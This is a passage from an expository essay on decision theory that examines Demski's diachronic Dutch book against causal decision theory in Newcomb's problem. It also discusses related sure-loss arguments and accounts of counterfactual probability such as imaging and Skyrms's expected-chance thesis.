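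Demski replied with bets too small to make going right attractive. In his first attempt, the agent agrees before the decision to pay 0.01 if it goes right, and to receive 0.02 if it goes right and a ray strikes. During the decision, the bookie offers it 0.001 for going right if it also agrees to pay back any 0.02 it receives. An agent that took both deals would lose 0.009 if it went right, with or without a ray, but nothing if it went left. Demski wanted a loss in every case, so he tried again.

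In the second attempt, the agent pays one millionth of a unit before the decision for a bet that pays 2 if it goes right and a ray strikes. The bet is worth about two millionths, so the agent buys it. During the decision, the bookie offers 0.1 millionths to cancel it. An agent that goes left cannot win the bet, so it sells and ends up 0.9 millionths poorer. The bet cannot change the agent's choice, because it never pays more than 2 and going left is better by 10.

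These numbers still do not guarantee a loss for every act. By the agent's counterfactual expectations, a ray would strike with probability one in a million even if it went right. The bet would then be worth two millionths, 20 times the bookie's offer, so an agent that went right would keep it. The bookie can't solve this by offering more, because the agent would never have paid more than two millionths to buy the bet.

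Demski's 2020 contract fixes the problem by subtracting the value that the agent counterfactually expects from the bet. At the same scale, the contract pays the agent 2 if it goes right and a ray strikes, but charges it two millionths whenever it goes right.

| Bet | Value before the decision | Value if the agent goes left | Counterfactual value if it goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt, 2019 | 2 millionths | 0 | 2 millionths |
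| 2020 contract at the same scale | Just under 2 millionths | 0 | 0 |

With the 2020 contract, the agent prefers to sell whichever way it goes, and it loses 0.9 millionths. The loss is guaranteed only if the sale still stands when a ray sends the agent right. A causal decision theorist could deny that the sale would stand, as in the seizure case, because an agent struck by a ray may not have chosen to sell anything. Keeping the bets small addresses the worry that betting will change the decision, but not this objection.

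### Selling as part of the act

The Dutch book also requires the agent to value the bet counterfactually when the bookie offers to buy it back. A commenter objected that CDT is a rule for making decisions, not for forming beliefs. Throughout Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent can assign probability 0.99 to the opaque box being full given that it takes one box. It uses 0.108 only to rank its acts, so it is unclear why it should price a bet by that number.

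Selling the bet is part of the agent's decision, because the bookie asks it to choose among four options, not to give an opinion about the box. The commenter came to see the offer the same way, as a step in a decision problem that a CDT agent has to evaluate by CDT. Separating beliefs from decisions makes the result look stranger, if anything. The agent never changes its mind about what one-boxing would indicate, and it expects the bet to pay $882 if it one-boxes, yet CDT ranks one-boxing and selling the bet for $25 above one-boxing and keeping it.

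For an agent that takes both boxes, the sale does not depend on any disputed way of valuing bets, because the bet is void and keeping it would leave the agent exactly $25 worse off. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, the simplest argument for two-boxing rests on a principle that forbids choosing an act you know would make you worse off than some identifiable alternative. That principle also covers this case.

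The counterfactual price matters if the agent takes one box, and it applies only if the sale is part of the decision. The table shows how the agent would respond to a single $25 offer from the bookie at other times, in the version where taking both boxes costs $1,000.

| When the bookie offers $25 | What the bet is worth to the agent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 0.1 × $882 = $88.20 | Keeps the bet |
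| During the decision | $0 whichever act it considers | Sells |
| After it has taken one box but not opened it | $882 | Keeps the bet |
| After it has taken both boxes | $0, because the bet is void | Sells |

A defender of CDT might object to treating the sale and the choice of boxes as a package. Rabinowicz makes a similar criticism of Levi, who inferred what price an agent would pay for a bet from its willingness to perform an act and bet on it together. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, an agent may be willing to act and bet together but unwilling to take the bet on its own. This criticism does not help against Demski's bookie, because CDT ranks selling above keeping with either choice of boxes, whereas accelerating is a good idea only if the driver also swerves.

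Pettigrew (2018) discusses a related dispute about ordinary Dutch books, over whether an agent's credences directly fix the price of a bet or the price should come from maximizing expected utility. One of his suggestions is to permit any price that either standard allows. An agent with that freedom might refuse the $25 because its ordinary probabilities still make the bet worth $88.20. But CDT ranks another option above refusing, so a causal decision theorist could defend the refusal only by relaxing CDT.

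### What the bookie has to know

Demski grants that a bookie who knew every logical fact would have an unfair advantage, because she could take money from any reasoner that assigns probabilities by a computable method. His own bookie uses only cdt(a), edt(a) and P(a), which Demski assumes the agent also knows.

An agent with limited computing time may not know its own expectations exactly, but the bookie can still complete the book if she and the agent share the same rough estimates. In the Newcomb example, with a sale at $50 and a buy-back at $25, she could replace the 108,000 in the contract with any number between 83,000 and 490,000. The agent would rather keep the bet if it took one box and the number were below 83,000, and it would not pay $50 at the start if the number were above 490,000.

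The agent might also suspect that the bookie has looked inside the box. Rabinowicz points out that this problem affects all bets, because an offer to bet on an event is often a sign that the other side has private information against it. Philosophers set the problem aside by imagining a bookie with no hidden motives, or a random mechanism that generates the offers. This works well for the two-stage book, because a machine given the three figures could make both offers without looking inside the box or watching the agent.

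By contrast, the seller's profit in Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer depends on a prediction of the buyer's choice, even if someone else makes the prediction. If she tossed a coin to decide which box to fill, each box would hold $3 half the time, and she would lose an average of 50 cents per sale. Demski's bookie would also lose her profit in Newcomb's problem if the predictor tossed a coin, but only because the agent's act would then be no evidence about the box, leaving no gap between counterfactual and conditional expectations to exploit. The cosmic-ray case has no predictor, and the gap comes from the chance that a ray will control the agent's act.

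## Whether changing a price between two moments is irrational

The agent in the two-stage book pays $50 for a bet and soon sells it back for $25. Investors also sell at a loss after bad news, and nobody thinks them irrational for it. Demski therefore needs a reason to think this change of price is irrational. Philosophers have debated which changes of price are irrational since the 1970s, mostly while arguing about how people should revise their beliefs.

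### Lewis's bets on a planned change of mind

Conditionalization is the rule that when you learn E and nothing more, your new probability for any claim should be your old probability for it given E. David Lewis devised a diachronic Dutch book to defend this rule, and Paul Teller first reported the argument in 1973.

In the earlier cricket example, the agent gives probability 0.5 to the match going ahead and 0.6 to a home win given that it does. If the agent learns that the match is on, conditionalization requires it to give a home win 0.6. Suppose it plans to give 0.5 instead. The bookie sells it a $1 bet on a home win for 60 cents, called off if there is no match. She also sells it a 5-cent side bet that pays 10 cents if the match goes ahead. Both prices are fair by the agent's probabilities. If the match goes ahead, she buys the first bet back for 50 cents, the agent's fair price by then.

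| What happens | Result on the called-off bet | Result on the side bet | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | $0 (refund) | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |
| Match goes ahead | −$0.10 (bought for $0.60, sold for $0.50) | +$0.05 | −$0.05 |

The side bet spreads the loss on the resale over both cases. If the agent planned to raise its probability to 0.7 instead, the bookie would buy the called-off bet for 60 cents, sell it back for 70, and still sell the agent the same side bet.

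The bookie can do this only because the agent planned the change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bas van Fraassen pointed out that a bookie has no such strategy against someone who simply ends up with a different probability, because she would not know in advance which side of the bets to take. A bookie who could foresee all of a person's prices could take money from anyone who ever changed their mind. In an example from Mahtani, a person thinks in the morning that the cricket has an even chance of being cancelled, and by lunchtime thinks the chance is 3/4. A bookie who foresaw this could buy a ticket from them for 50p that pays £1 if the cricket is cancelled, then sell it back at lunchtime for 75p. The person would lose 25p without having done anything wrong. A loss on a resale suggests a fault only if the bookie could have planned it from the attitudes the person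 had at the start.

The CDT agent meets this condition. Before deciding, it knows its counterfactual expectations and that it will rank its options by them, so the bookie can plan the resale as she does with the cricket bettor.

It is less clear that the fault is an inconsistency like Alan's two prices for the whale tickets. The cricket bettor values a bet on a home win, given a match, at 60 cents but plans to value it at 50 cents. According to the encyclopedia, there is a tension in holding both attitudes at once, but it is less like an inconsistency than Alan's because the planned figure is not the bettor's present conditional probability. The encyclopedia also describes a result by Gallow (2019) that makes diachronic books harder to interpret: if the things a person might learn overlap, even someone who always conditionalizes can face a sure loss. Learning either of two overlapping claims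 raises the probability that both are true, so a bookie can foresee the rise and bet on it.

### Distrusting a later self

The best-known reason for doubting diachronic Dutch books is that one of them supports the Reflection Principle. Reflection requires your current probability for a claim, given that you will later assign it probability r, to be r. Mahtani's example is Delia, who starts the evening 70% confident that kebabs are healthy. She thinks there is a 20% chance that by 10pm she will be drunk and 90% confident that they are healthy. Her current probability for the claim, given that this happens, is still only 0.7, so she violates Reflection.

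A bookie sells Delia a ticket for 4p that pays 20p if her confidence that kebabs are healthy is 0.9 at 10pm. He also buys a ticket from her for 70p that pays £1 if kebabs are healthy, but this sale is called off unless her confidence is 0.9 at 10pm. If it is, he then sells her an identical £1 ticket for 90p. She gains 16p on the first ticket and loses 20p by selling at 70p and buying at 90p, so she loses 4p overall. If her confidence is not 0.9, she loses the 4p she paid for the first ticket.

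Yet Delia seems sensible, because nobody should defer to an opinion they expect to form while drunk. The same is true of an opinion they expect to hold after forgetting something. In William Talbott's example, someone remembers eating spaghetti last night. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, so she expects that in a year, when she has forgotten the meal, she will give only a 0.1 probability to having eaten spaghetti that night, but this gives her no reason to doubt it now.

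Delia's earlier and later selves disagree, but she has an excuse because she thinks her later opinion will be mistaken. A defender of causal decision theory (CDT) cannot excuse the two-stage agent in this way, because CDT itself recommends selling at the later price, and the earlier price follows from the agent's ordinary probabilities. The defender has to maintain that both prices are correct.

Two philosophers have tried to explain why Delia's loss does not count against her, and we can test their explanations on Demski's book. Mahtani proposes that a set of bets shows incoherence only if it loses money under every interpretation of the claims involved. Alan's bets meet this condition, since he loses 10p whatever "whale" means. But if "credence" meant something else, Delia's first two bets could pay out on nights when the bookie never offers the third, and she might make a profit.

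Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, rejects this test because people bet on propositions, not on uninterpreted sentences. He objects instead that the bookie must know Delia's confidence at 10pm infallibly. Suppose it has reached 0.9 but the bookie doesn't notice, so he doesn't offer the last ticket. Delia is then 86p ahead if kebabs turn out to be unhealthy. Having Delia tell him her confidence would not help, because Rescorla thinks people can be wrong about that too. He argues that someone who follows a rule other than conditionalization faces a sure loss even if the bookie is fallible, but he leaves open whether this makes the person irrational.

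Neither explanation helps the CDT agent much. Demski's bookie makes her second offer regardless of what the agent is thinking, so she doesn't need to detect its mental state. She does need to know the agent's expectations roughly to set her prices, but a bookie dealing with Alan also has to know his prices. Because the agent sells back the same bet it bought, it loses $25 whatever the words in the contract mean.

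### Whether the agent has learned its act

Another defense is that the agent has a good reason to change its price. New information often justifies selling at a loss, and when the agent considers one-boxing, it knows that it is going to one-box, which it did not know when it bought the bet.

Demski replies that the agent observes nothing between the two offers. When the agent considers an act, it asks what would happen if it performed the act, but it doesn't learn that it will. It considers one-boxing and two-boxing in turn, and it can't have learned that it will do both.

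This reply is weaker if deliberation itself provides evidence. On Schwarz's view, an agent that settles on two-boxing becomes confident that it will two-box, so it has good reason to take $25 for a bet that it now expects to be void. In the discussion below Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Gallow suggests that an agent's plans need to be consistent over time only when it learns nothing unexpected. Schwarz accepts this and adds that the result of a coin toss would count as unexpected. By that standard, an agent that gave itself a 10% chance of one-boxing and then settled on one-boxing might also have learned something unexpected.

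Demski's second reply applies regardless of when the agent learns its act. He accepts that an agent may buy a bet, learn something, and then sell the bet at a loss, but says it should not be certain in advance that it will sell no matter what it learns. An agent that really learned its act would keep the bet if it learned that it would one-box, and sell it if it learned that it would two-box.

The CDT agent ranks selling the bet above keeping it whether it one-boxes or two-boxes. If it one-boxes, it values the bet at zero only because it does not treat its act as evidence about the box. Learning can therefore explain why a two-boxer sells, but not why CDT also recommends that a one-boxer sell.

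### An agent that sees the offer coming

Demski concludes that an agent certain to sell the bet back should not have bought it. A CDT agent that foresees the resale can agree and refuse to pay $50 for the bet. Oesterheld and Conitzer insist that the buyer in their own scheme knows all the rules. Demski's bookie makes no money from an agent that well informed.

The bookie can get around this by offering the later deal whether or not the agent took the earlier one, a device from *Dutch-Booking CDT*. During the decision, she offers the agent $25 for a promise to pay her whatever the bet would pay its owner. An agent that owns the bet can keep this promise by passing on the bet's winnings, so for this agent the deal amounts to selling the bet. An agent that does not own the bet will also accept, because by its counterfactual expectations the promise costs nothing whichever act it performs.

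The table gives the agent's expected results on these deals before the decision, when it still uses its ordinary probabilities.

| | Accepts the later deal | Refuses the later deal |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the bet for $50 | −$25.00, for certain | +$38.20 on average |
| Does not buy the bet | −$63.20 on average | $0 |

An agent that foresees everything knows that it will accept the later deal, so it is choosing only between the two figures in the left column. It buys the bet and loses $25 for certain, although it would have lost nothing by refusing both deals. Foresight no longer prevents the loss, but the loss now results from two acts that each make sense given the other. Schwarz has defended CDT in a case with this structure.

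### Newcomb Insurance

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* presents Newcomb Insurance, a case from Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. An agent first faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor forecast that the agent would one-box, and nothing otherwise. Before seeing inside, the agent must then bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

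| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that the forecast was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that the forecast was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet that the forecast was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet that the forecast was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

An agent that trusts the predictor will bet at the second stage that he was right, and it foresees this at the first stage. If it is confident that he forecast one-boxing, it expects $125 from taking one box and $25 from taking two, so it takes one. If it is confident that he forecast two-boxing, it expects −$75 from taking one box and $25 from taking two, so it takes two. CDT therefore leads the agent to the plan in the first row or the third. But whatever the forecast was, the fourth row is $50 better than the first, and the second row is $50 better than the third.

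This is not a Dutch book, because an agent that one-boxes and bets that the forecast was right will probably leave with $125. Ahmed is attacking the principle behind two-boxing, that you should never choose an act you know to be worse than some identifiable alternative. He argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences, where CDT violates it. An EDT agent would also follow the first row, but this is no objection to EDT, which does not accept the principle.

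Schwarz denies that the principle extends to sequences. An agent should make the best of the situation it is in, and at each stage it controls only its present act. Schwarz compares the agent's future acts to another person's, which it can predict but not control. The first and fourth rows differ at both stages, so an agent following the first cannot reach the fourth by changing one choice. If it took two boxes and still bet that the forecast was right, it would expect $25 instead of $125. If it took one box and bet that the forecast was wrong, it would get $75.

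Schwarz also shows that being able to commit to a whole plan can leave an agent worse off. Suppose the agent can toss a fair coin to choose its boxes, and the predictor foresees its intentions but not the coin. If the agent must choose a complete plan, the only one it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet that the forecast was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. If it faces the choices separately, it can settle on taking one box, bet that the forecast was right, and get $125. The agent does worse with the complete plan because the predictor is less likely to put money in the box. He concludes that a plan which is best when chosen as a whole need not consist of acts that are best when chosen singly.

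His defense can also cover some sure losses. In Ahmed's button case, an agent that presses and then bets that the predictor was right is certain to lose 50 cents. Whether pressing is a stable choice depends on what the agent would have done if it had not pressed. Schwarz suggests that it might still have believed that the predictor expected it to press. In that case it would have refused the bet and broken even, so pressing was not stable. The suggestion is plausible in Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer can imagine taking only the opaque box while knowing it is empty.

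### Paying to undo one's own purchase

Schwarz's defense does not apply to Demski's original two-stage Dutch book. The agent could have avoided its loss by changing one act, the purchase, which it fully controlled at the time. If it foresaw the sale, it had no excuse for buying. If it did not, it lost money because of a surprise, and the defense is unnecessary.

The version with the promise resembles Newcomb Insurance more closely. If the agent declines the bet but still accepts the later deal, its expected loss rises from $25 to $63.20. If it takes the bet but refuses the later deal, it gives up $25 for a bet that is worth nothing by its counterfactual expectations. Refusing both deals would be better, but the agent never controls both acts at once. Schwarz can therefore say that the agent does the best it can at each stage.

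But the two cases differ in an important way, which is whether the agent's preferences reverse. Schwarz points out that they do not in Newcomb Insurance. At both stages, the agent would rather have taken two boxes and bet that the forecast was wrong, and thinks that betting that the forecast was right is better given that it takes one box. In the two-stage book, its preference about the later deal does reverse. Before deciding, it would rather refuse the deal, and would even pay for a way to make itself refuse. During the decision, it prefers accepting to refusing whichever choice of boxes it makes, although it has received no news and wants the same things.

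A limit on what the agent controls can explain why it cannot carry out its earlier preference, but not why the preference changed. The preference changed because the agent stopped counting its act as evidence about the box. A causal decision theorist can reply that the theory requires this at the moment of choice, and that the agent knew it would happen. On this view, the agent loses money because it uses two different measures for two different purposes. This reply is consistent, but it succeeds only if the counterfactual measure is the right one for pricing a side bet.

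### Whether conditional expectations are safe

If EDT agents lost money in the same way, the two-stage book would be a poor reason to require counterfactual expectations to match conditional ones. Even in 2019, when Demski wrote that only CDT was vulnerable to his kind of book, he was unsure how much weight to give Dutch-book arguments.

He later argued that EDT is dynamically consistent wherever payoffs depend on the acts an agent performs and not on its policy, meaning what it would do in situations that may never arise. An agent is dynamically consistent if it never wants, in advance, to change a choice that it will later make. Picture everything the agent might observe and do as a branching tree. Choosing an act at one point affects the payoffs only on the branches beyond that point. Before reaching point h, the agent counts its later act there as contributing

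P(the agent reaches h) × E(U | it reaches h and performs the act)

to its overall expectation. When it arrives, it ranks its acts by the second factor alone. Multiplying every act's value by the same probability cannot change their order, so the earlier and later rankings agree.

The argument applies to the ordinary Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent wants to one-box both before and after the prediction. Before the prediction, a CDT agent would choose to bind itself to one-boxing, but it will two-box if left free. Demski acknowledges that CDT also looks consistent if you ask instead whether the agent would want an intervention to change its later act. A two-boxer would not, since the intervention would not change the prediction. He finds this less convincing because the same agent would still choose to bind itself.

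The restriction to acts excludes the transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent sees into both boxes before choosing. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and put in the million if he forecast that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice is not evidence about contents it can already see. Before the forecast, it expects only 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, while an agent that would leave the $1,000 expects about $990,000. The EDT agent would therefore pay, say, $500 to bind itself beforehand, and would end up $500 poorer than an agent that left the $1,000 without being bound. That loss is certain, but only by comparison with a plan that the EDT agent would not carry out. The same is true of the 20-cent loss in the opt-out version of the Adversarial Offer. A CDT agent would also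 pay to bind itself, so the case does not favor CDT.

Frank Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2008) describes a case where an EDT agent loses money on average. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games, and before each game Mary must bet on one of them. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Just before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win. If he says she will win, she prefers $2 to $1 and backs the Red Sox. If he says she will lose, she prefers losing $1 to losing $2 and again backs the Red Sox. So she always backs the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents per game (0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70). Backing the Yankees every time would gain her an average of 70 cents per game.

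Mary's loss is predictable but not sure, since she wins $2 whenever the Red Sox win. A seller could turn it into a sure loss by offering to silence the predictor for 10 cents. Mary would pay, because without the announcement she would back the Yankees. She would then be 10 cents worse off, whatever the result, than if she had listened and backed the Yankees anyway. This does not contradict Demski's argument, because how often Mary hears good news depends on which team she would back after hearing it.

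Two-boxers say they end up poorer in Newcomb's problem only because the predictor gave them worse options. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Ian Wells describes a case where, he argues, EDT agents end up poorer than CDT agents who had the same opportunities. Ahmed replied that Wells had not described such a case. Even if Wells is right, his case shows only that EDT agents do worse than CDT agents, not that they lose money however things turn out. The same is true of the case in which Weatherson finds that EDT predictably does worse than CDT over several choices.

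EDT agents can suffer a true sure loss in the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, and "thirders" think 1/3.

In 2010 R. A. Briggs published a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. In a simple example of such a book, Beauty makes an even-money bet of $2.50 on heads on Sunday, which she considers fair. Each time she wakes, the bookie offers her a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. If she accepts now, she can be confident that she accepts on any other waking, so she expects to win $2 in total if the coin landed tails. As a thirder, she values accepting at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about 33 cents.

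| Coin | Sunday's bet | Bets on waking | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +$2.50 | −$3.00 | −$0.50 |
| Tails | −$2.50 | +$2.00 | −$0.50 |

A halfer who follows EDT would decline the waking bets, which she values at −50 cents. But in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015), Vincent Conitzer constructed a variant in which EDT agents are sure to lose money, whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument assumes that Beauty's act on one waking is evidence about her acts on others, even if she sees something different on them, as long as the situations are symmetric. An EDT agent could avoid the loss by denying that her act is evidence in those cases.

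CDT does no better here. Christopher Hitchcock published a Dutch book against halfers who follow CDT in 2004, and *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) adds one against thirders who follow it. The 2020 paper attributes CDT's vulnerability to letting the values of outcomes that the agent knows are impossible influence its decision. Similarly, the agent in Demski's book prices a bet on one-boxing as if the box had an 89.2% chance of being empty, although it thinks the box would be empty only 1% of the time that it one-boxes. The books against EDT rely instead on Beauty's memory loss, which lets her count the same winnings on two separate occasions, and they need no such gap between probabilities.

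## What counterfactual probabilities measure and how bets on them are settled

If the agent in the two-stage book changes its price because it uses different measures for different purposes, its defenders need to explain what the counterfactual figure measures. Philosophers have developed several accounts, mostly to explain how confident people should be in sentences such as "if this had happened, that would have happened".

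### Facts and counterfactuals

The earlier Oswald example comes from the philosopher Ernest Adams, who in 1970 contrasted the near-certain "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" with the doubtful "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Philosophers call the first sentence an indicative conditional and the second a counterfactual, although they also use "counterfactual" when discussing acts a person may still perform.

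Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, gives an example in which one person's conditional and counterfactual opinions differ at first and later agree. Jim, an investor who almost never loses money, is considering ostrich-farming futures, which an outsider thinks are a bubble. She can reasonably think that if Jim does invest, he will make a lot of money, but that if he were to invest, he would lose a lot. When she supposes as a fact that Jim invests, she treats this as evidence that the market is better than she thought, but when she supposes it counterfactually, she sets aside whatever would lead him to invest and keeps her own view of the market. Once she has seen how the futures performed, she can learn nothing more about them from Jim's decision, so her two opinions agree.

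Elstein and Williams point out that people also need counterfactual supposition outside decision-making, to test explanations. Someone investigating an explosion learns little by supposing as a fact that a certain chemical was present, because she already knows that the explosion happened. She has to ask whether an explosion would have followed if the chemical had been there. Assigning different probabilities under the two kinds of supposition is therefore not a mistake in itself.

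### Imaging

Conditioning on an act means discarding every possibility in which the agent does not perform it, and scaling up the rest in proportion. Imaging, which David Lewis described in 1976, discards nothing. It moves the probability of each possible world to the closest world in which the agent performs the act. If w is a world and w(a) is the closest world to it where the agent performs a, then

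P(s | do(a)) = the sum of P(w) over every world w such that s is true at w(a).

A world where the agent already performs *a* is its own closest world, so it keeps its probability. The table applies both methods to Newcomb's problem for the agent that gives itself a 10% chance of one-boxing.

| Possibility | Before supposing | Conditioning on one-boxing | Imaging on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.099 | 0.99 | 0.108 |
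| One box, empty | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.892 |
| Two boxes, full | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, empty | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |

Imaging gives 0.108 because it moves the 0.009 to the world where the agent takes one box and it is full, and the 0.891 to the world where the agent takes one box and it is empty. This assumes that the box has the same contents in the closest world. An agent that thought the prediction depended on its decision would reject that assumption. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, states the usual causal assumption as a constraint on imaging, which must leave a state's probability unchanged if the agent is certain that the state is causally independent of its acts. To illustrate the difference between evidence and causal effect, she notes that owning a Rolex is evidence that you are rich, although buying one makes you poorer.

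Simple imaging also assumes that there is always a single closest world. *Subjunctive conditional probability* (Schwarz 2018) explains that many people find this implausible because, if nobody tossed the coin in his pocket, someone who knew all the laws of physics and the complete state of the universe still couldn't tell how it would have landed. In 1982, Peter Gärdenfors proposed a more general version in which a world's probability can be divided among several worlds. If a fair coin is not tossed in a world, half of that world's probability moves to a world where the coin lands heads and half to a world where it lands tails.

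### Expected chances

A natural way to divide the probability is by objective chance, meaning the probability that the physical set-up itself gives to an outcome, whatever anyone believes. Brian Skyrms proposed that a person's credence (degree of belief) in a counterfactual should equal the conditional chance they expect:

P(if A were the case, B would be) = Σ x · P(Ch(B | A) = x),

where Ch(B | A) is the chance of B given A, usually just before the time that A concerns. For example, Schultheis, in *Counterfactual Probability*, considers a coin that nobody flipped. Someone who is equally confident that its chance of heads was 30% and that it was 60% should be 45% confident that it would have landed heads.

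A player faces a machine with a button. Good machines pay out with probability 0.9 when someone presses the button, bad machines pay out with probability 0.1, and neither type pays out if no one presses it. The two types are equally common, and the player cannot tell them apart. But bad machines attract him in ways he does not notice, so he presses the button with probability 0.9 on a bad machine and 0.1 on a good one.

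By Skyrms's thesis, the probability that the machine would pay if he pressed is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The probability that it pays given that he presses is

(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18.

Fusco, in *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*, describes this kind of difference as one between the expectation of a ratio and a ratio of expectations. The chance that the player presses and wins is 0.09 for either type of machine. Dividing this by the chance of a press, which is 0.1 for one type and 0.9 for the other, gives ratios of 0.9 and 0.1, so the expectation of the ratio is 0.5. The ratio of expectations is 0.09 divided by the average chance of a press, 0.5, which gives 0.18.

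General imaging also gives 0.5, and it shows that the difference arises because the machine is bad nine times out of ten when the player presses and good nine times out of ten when he walks away.

| What the player does | Probability | Probability that a press pays or would have paid |
|---|---|---|
| Presses | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Walks away | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Either | 1 | 0.50 |

The conditional probability counts only the machines that the player presses, while the counterfactual probability also counts the ones he leaves alone. Schwarz's general rule is that the two probabilities are equal if and only if learning that A is true would leave the counterfactual probability unchanged. The rule assumes that supposing something you are already sure of changes nothing. In this case, learning that the player presses would lower the counterfactual probability from 0.5 to 0.18.

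### The case for each figure

Suppose a payout is worth $100 and pressing costs $30. Pressing is then worth $50 − $30 = $20 using the counterfactual probability and $18 − $30 = −$12 using the conditional probability. So a CDT agent presses and an EDT agent walks away.

A defender of 0.5 will say that pressing cannot turn a good machine into a bad one. The player does not know which type he has, but a press would win with whatever chance his machine has. Bradley offers a way to strengthen this argument. He thinks people should match their credence in a counterfactual to the conditional credence they expect an expert to have, where the expert reasons perfectly and knows everything that anyone could know at the time. Such an expert would know the machine's type, so the player's press would tell her nothing about it, and her conditional probability of a payout would be 0.9 or 0.1. The player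 expects her figure to be 0.5 on average, so his credence in the counterfactual should also be 0.5.

A defender of 0.18 will reply that the player collects money only when he presses, and that the machine is usually bad when he does. Given that he presses, his expectation of the expert's figure should be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, which is again 0.18. The appeal to an expert therefore does not resolve the disagreement. Both sides would defer to her if they could ask, but they disagree about whether a player who cannot ask should average her possible answers over all the machines or only over those he presses.

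The defender of 0.5 also has to be careful about what counts as a chance. Over many presses, 18% of the machines pay, and treating this frequency as the chance would make Skyrms's formula yield 0.18. Schwarz discusses a medical case with the same problem, in which an act is a symptom of a disease but does not cause it. He concludes that the chances in Skyrms's thesis must not be mere statistical correlations. The thesis therefore relies on a prior judgment about which features of the situation to hold fixed, much as imaging relies on a judgment about which worlds are closest.

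### Bets on what did not happen

If both figures are fair prices, they should be prices for different bets. A called-off bet on a payout costs 18 cents per dollar, and the bookie returns the 18 cents if the player walks away. A bet on the counterfactual would stay open in that case, and it pays $1 if the machine would have paid had the player pressed the button. Opening the machine could show that it was good, which would make a win likely but not establish one. A believer in simple imaging can insist that there is a fact about what the machine would have done, but the bookie has no way to discover it.

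The bet is easier to settle in Newcomb's problem. If the agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one full, a causal decision theorist will say that it would also have found the million by taking only the opaque box, and that the bet should pay. Under this rule, a bet that the opaque box would be full if the agent took only that box is the same as a bet that the box is full. It costs 10.8 cents per dollar, while the called-off bet costs 99 cents. But someone who thinks the prediction depends on the decision will object to the rule, because they think an empty box might have been full if the agent had taken only that box, so the parties have to agree on a theory of counterfactuals before they can settle the bet.

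Events after the choice can also settle a counterfactual bet, which is a problem for Skyrms's thesis. In an example from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, you refuse to bet on a fair coin, and it lands heads. It seems true that if you had bet on heads, you would have won. But on Skyrms's thesis, the probability of this counterfactual is only 0.5, because that was the chance of heads just before the toss, and seeing one toss gives you no reason to revise your estimate of that chance. Bradley's expert does better because she has also seen the coin land, so she assigns the counterfactual a probability of 1.

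Schwarz adds the case of a cat that spent the night in one of two laboratory rooms. The chance of a fatal dose of radiation was 0.99 in the first room and 0.98 in the second, but the cat came out unharmed. We should not conclude that the cat would almost certainly have died in the second room, since it may well have been there. Schwarz suggests limiting the expected-chance account to people who have no direct information about how the chance process turned out. An agent choosing an act usually meets this condition because the outcome is still to come, but a bookie settling bets afterwards often does not. Santorio (2025), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals Are Counterfactual Probabilities*, rejects conditional chances altogether and instead uses the chance of B under the counterfactual supposition of A.

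### A price for each contract

Zhang (2024), in *On the Dutch Book Method for Conditionals*, argues that different notions of a fair bet support different probabilities for the same conditional. She represents each possible way of settling the bets by a function that gives the payment on every $1 bet, which can be any amount from $0 to $1. She then proves that, for any finite set of these functions, a person's prices avoid a Dutch book exactly when there are probabilities for the functions that make every price equal to the average payment on its bet.

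The price of a bet on a simple conditional depends on what the bet pays when the condition is false. The bet could return its price, as an ordinary called-off bet does. Alternatively, the cases can be divided into groups, and the bet could return what it would have cost within the group that contains the actual case. In the machine example, the groups are the good machines and the bad ones.

| What happens | Probability | Payment if the bookie refunds the price | Payment if the refund depends on the type |
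|---|---|---|---|
| Presses, machine pays | 0.09 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Presses, machine does not pay | 0.41 | $0 | $0 |
| Walks away from a good machine | 0.45 | $0.18 | $0.90 |
| Walks away from a bad machine | 0.05 | $0.18 | $0.10 |
| Fair price | | $0.18 | $0.50 |

Refunding the price gives P(B | A). Refunding by type gives

Σ P(X) · P(B | A and X),

where X ranges over the groups. This is the earlier formula for P(s | do(a)), with the groups in place of the settings of whatever influences the act.

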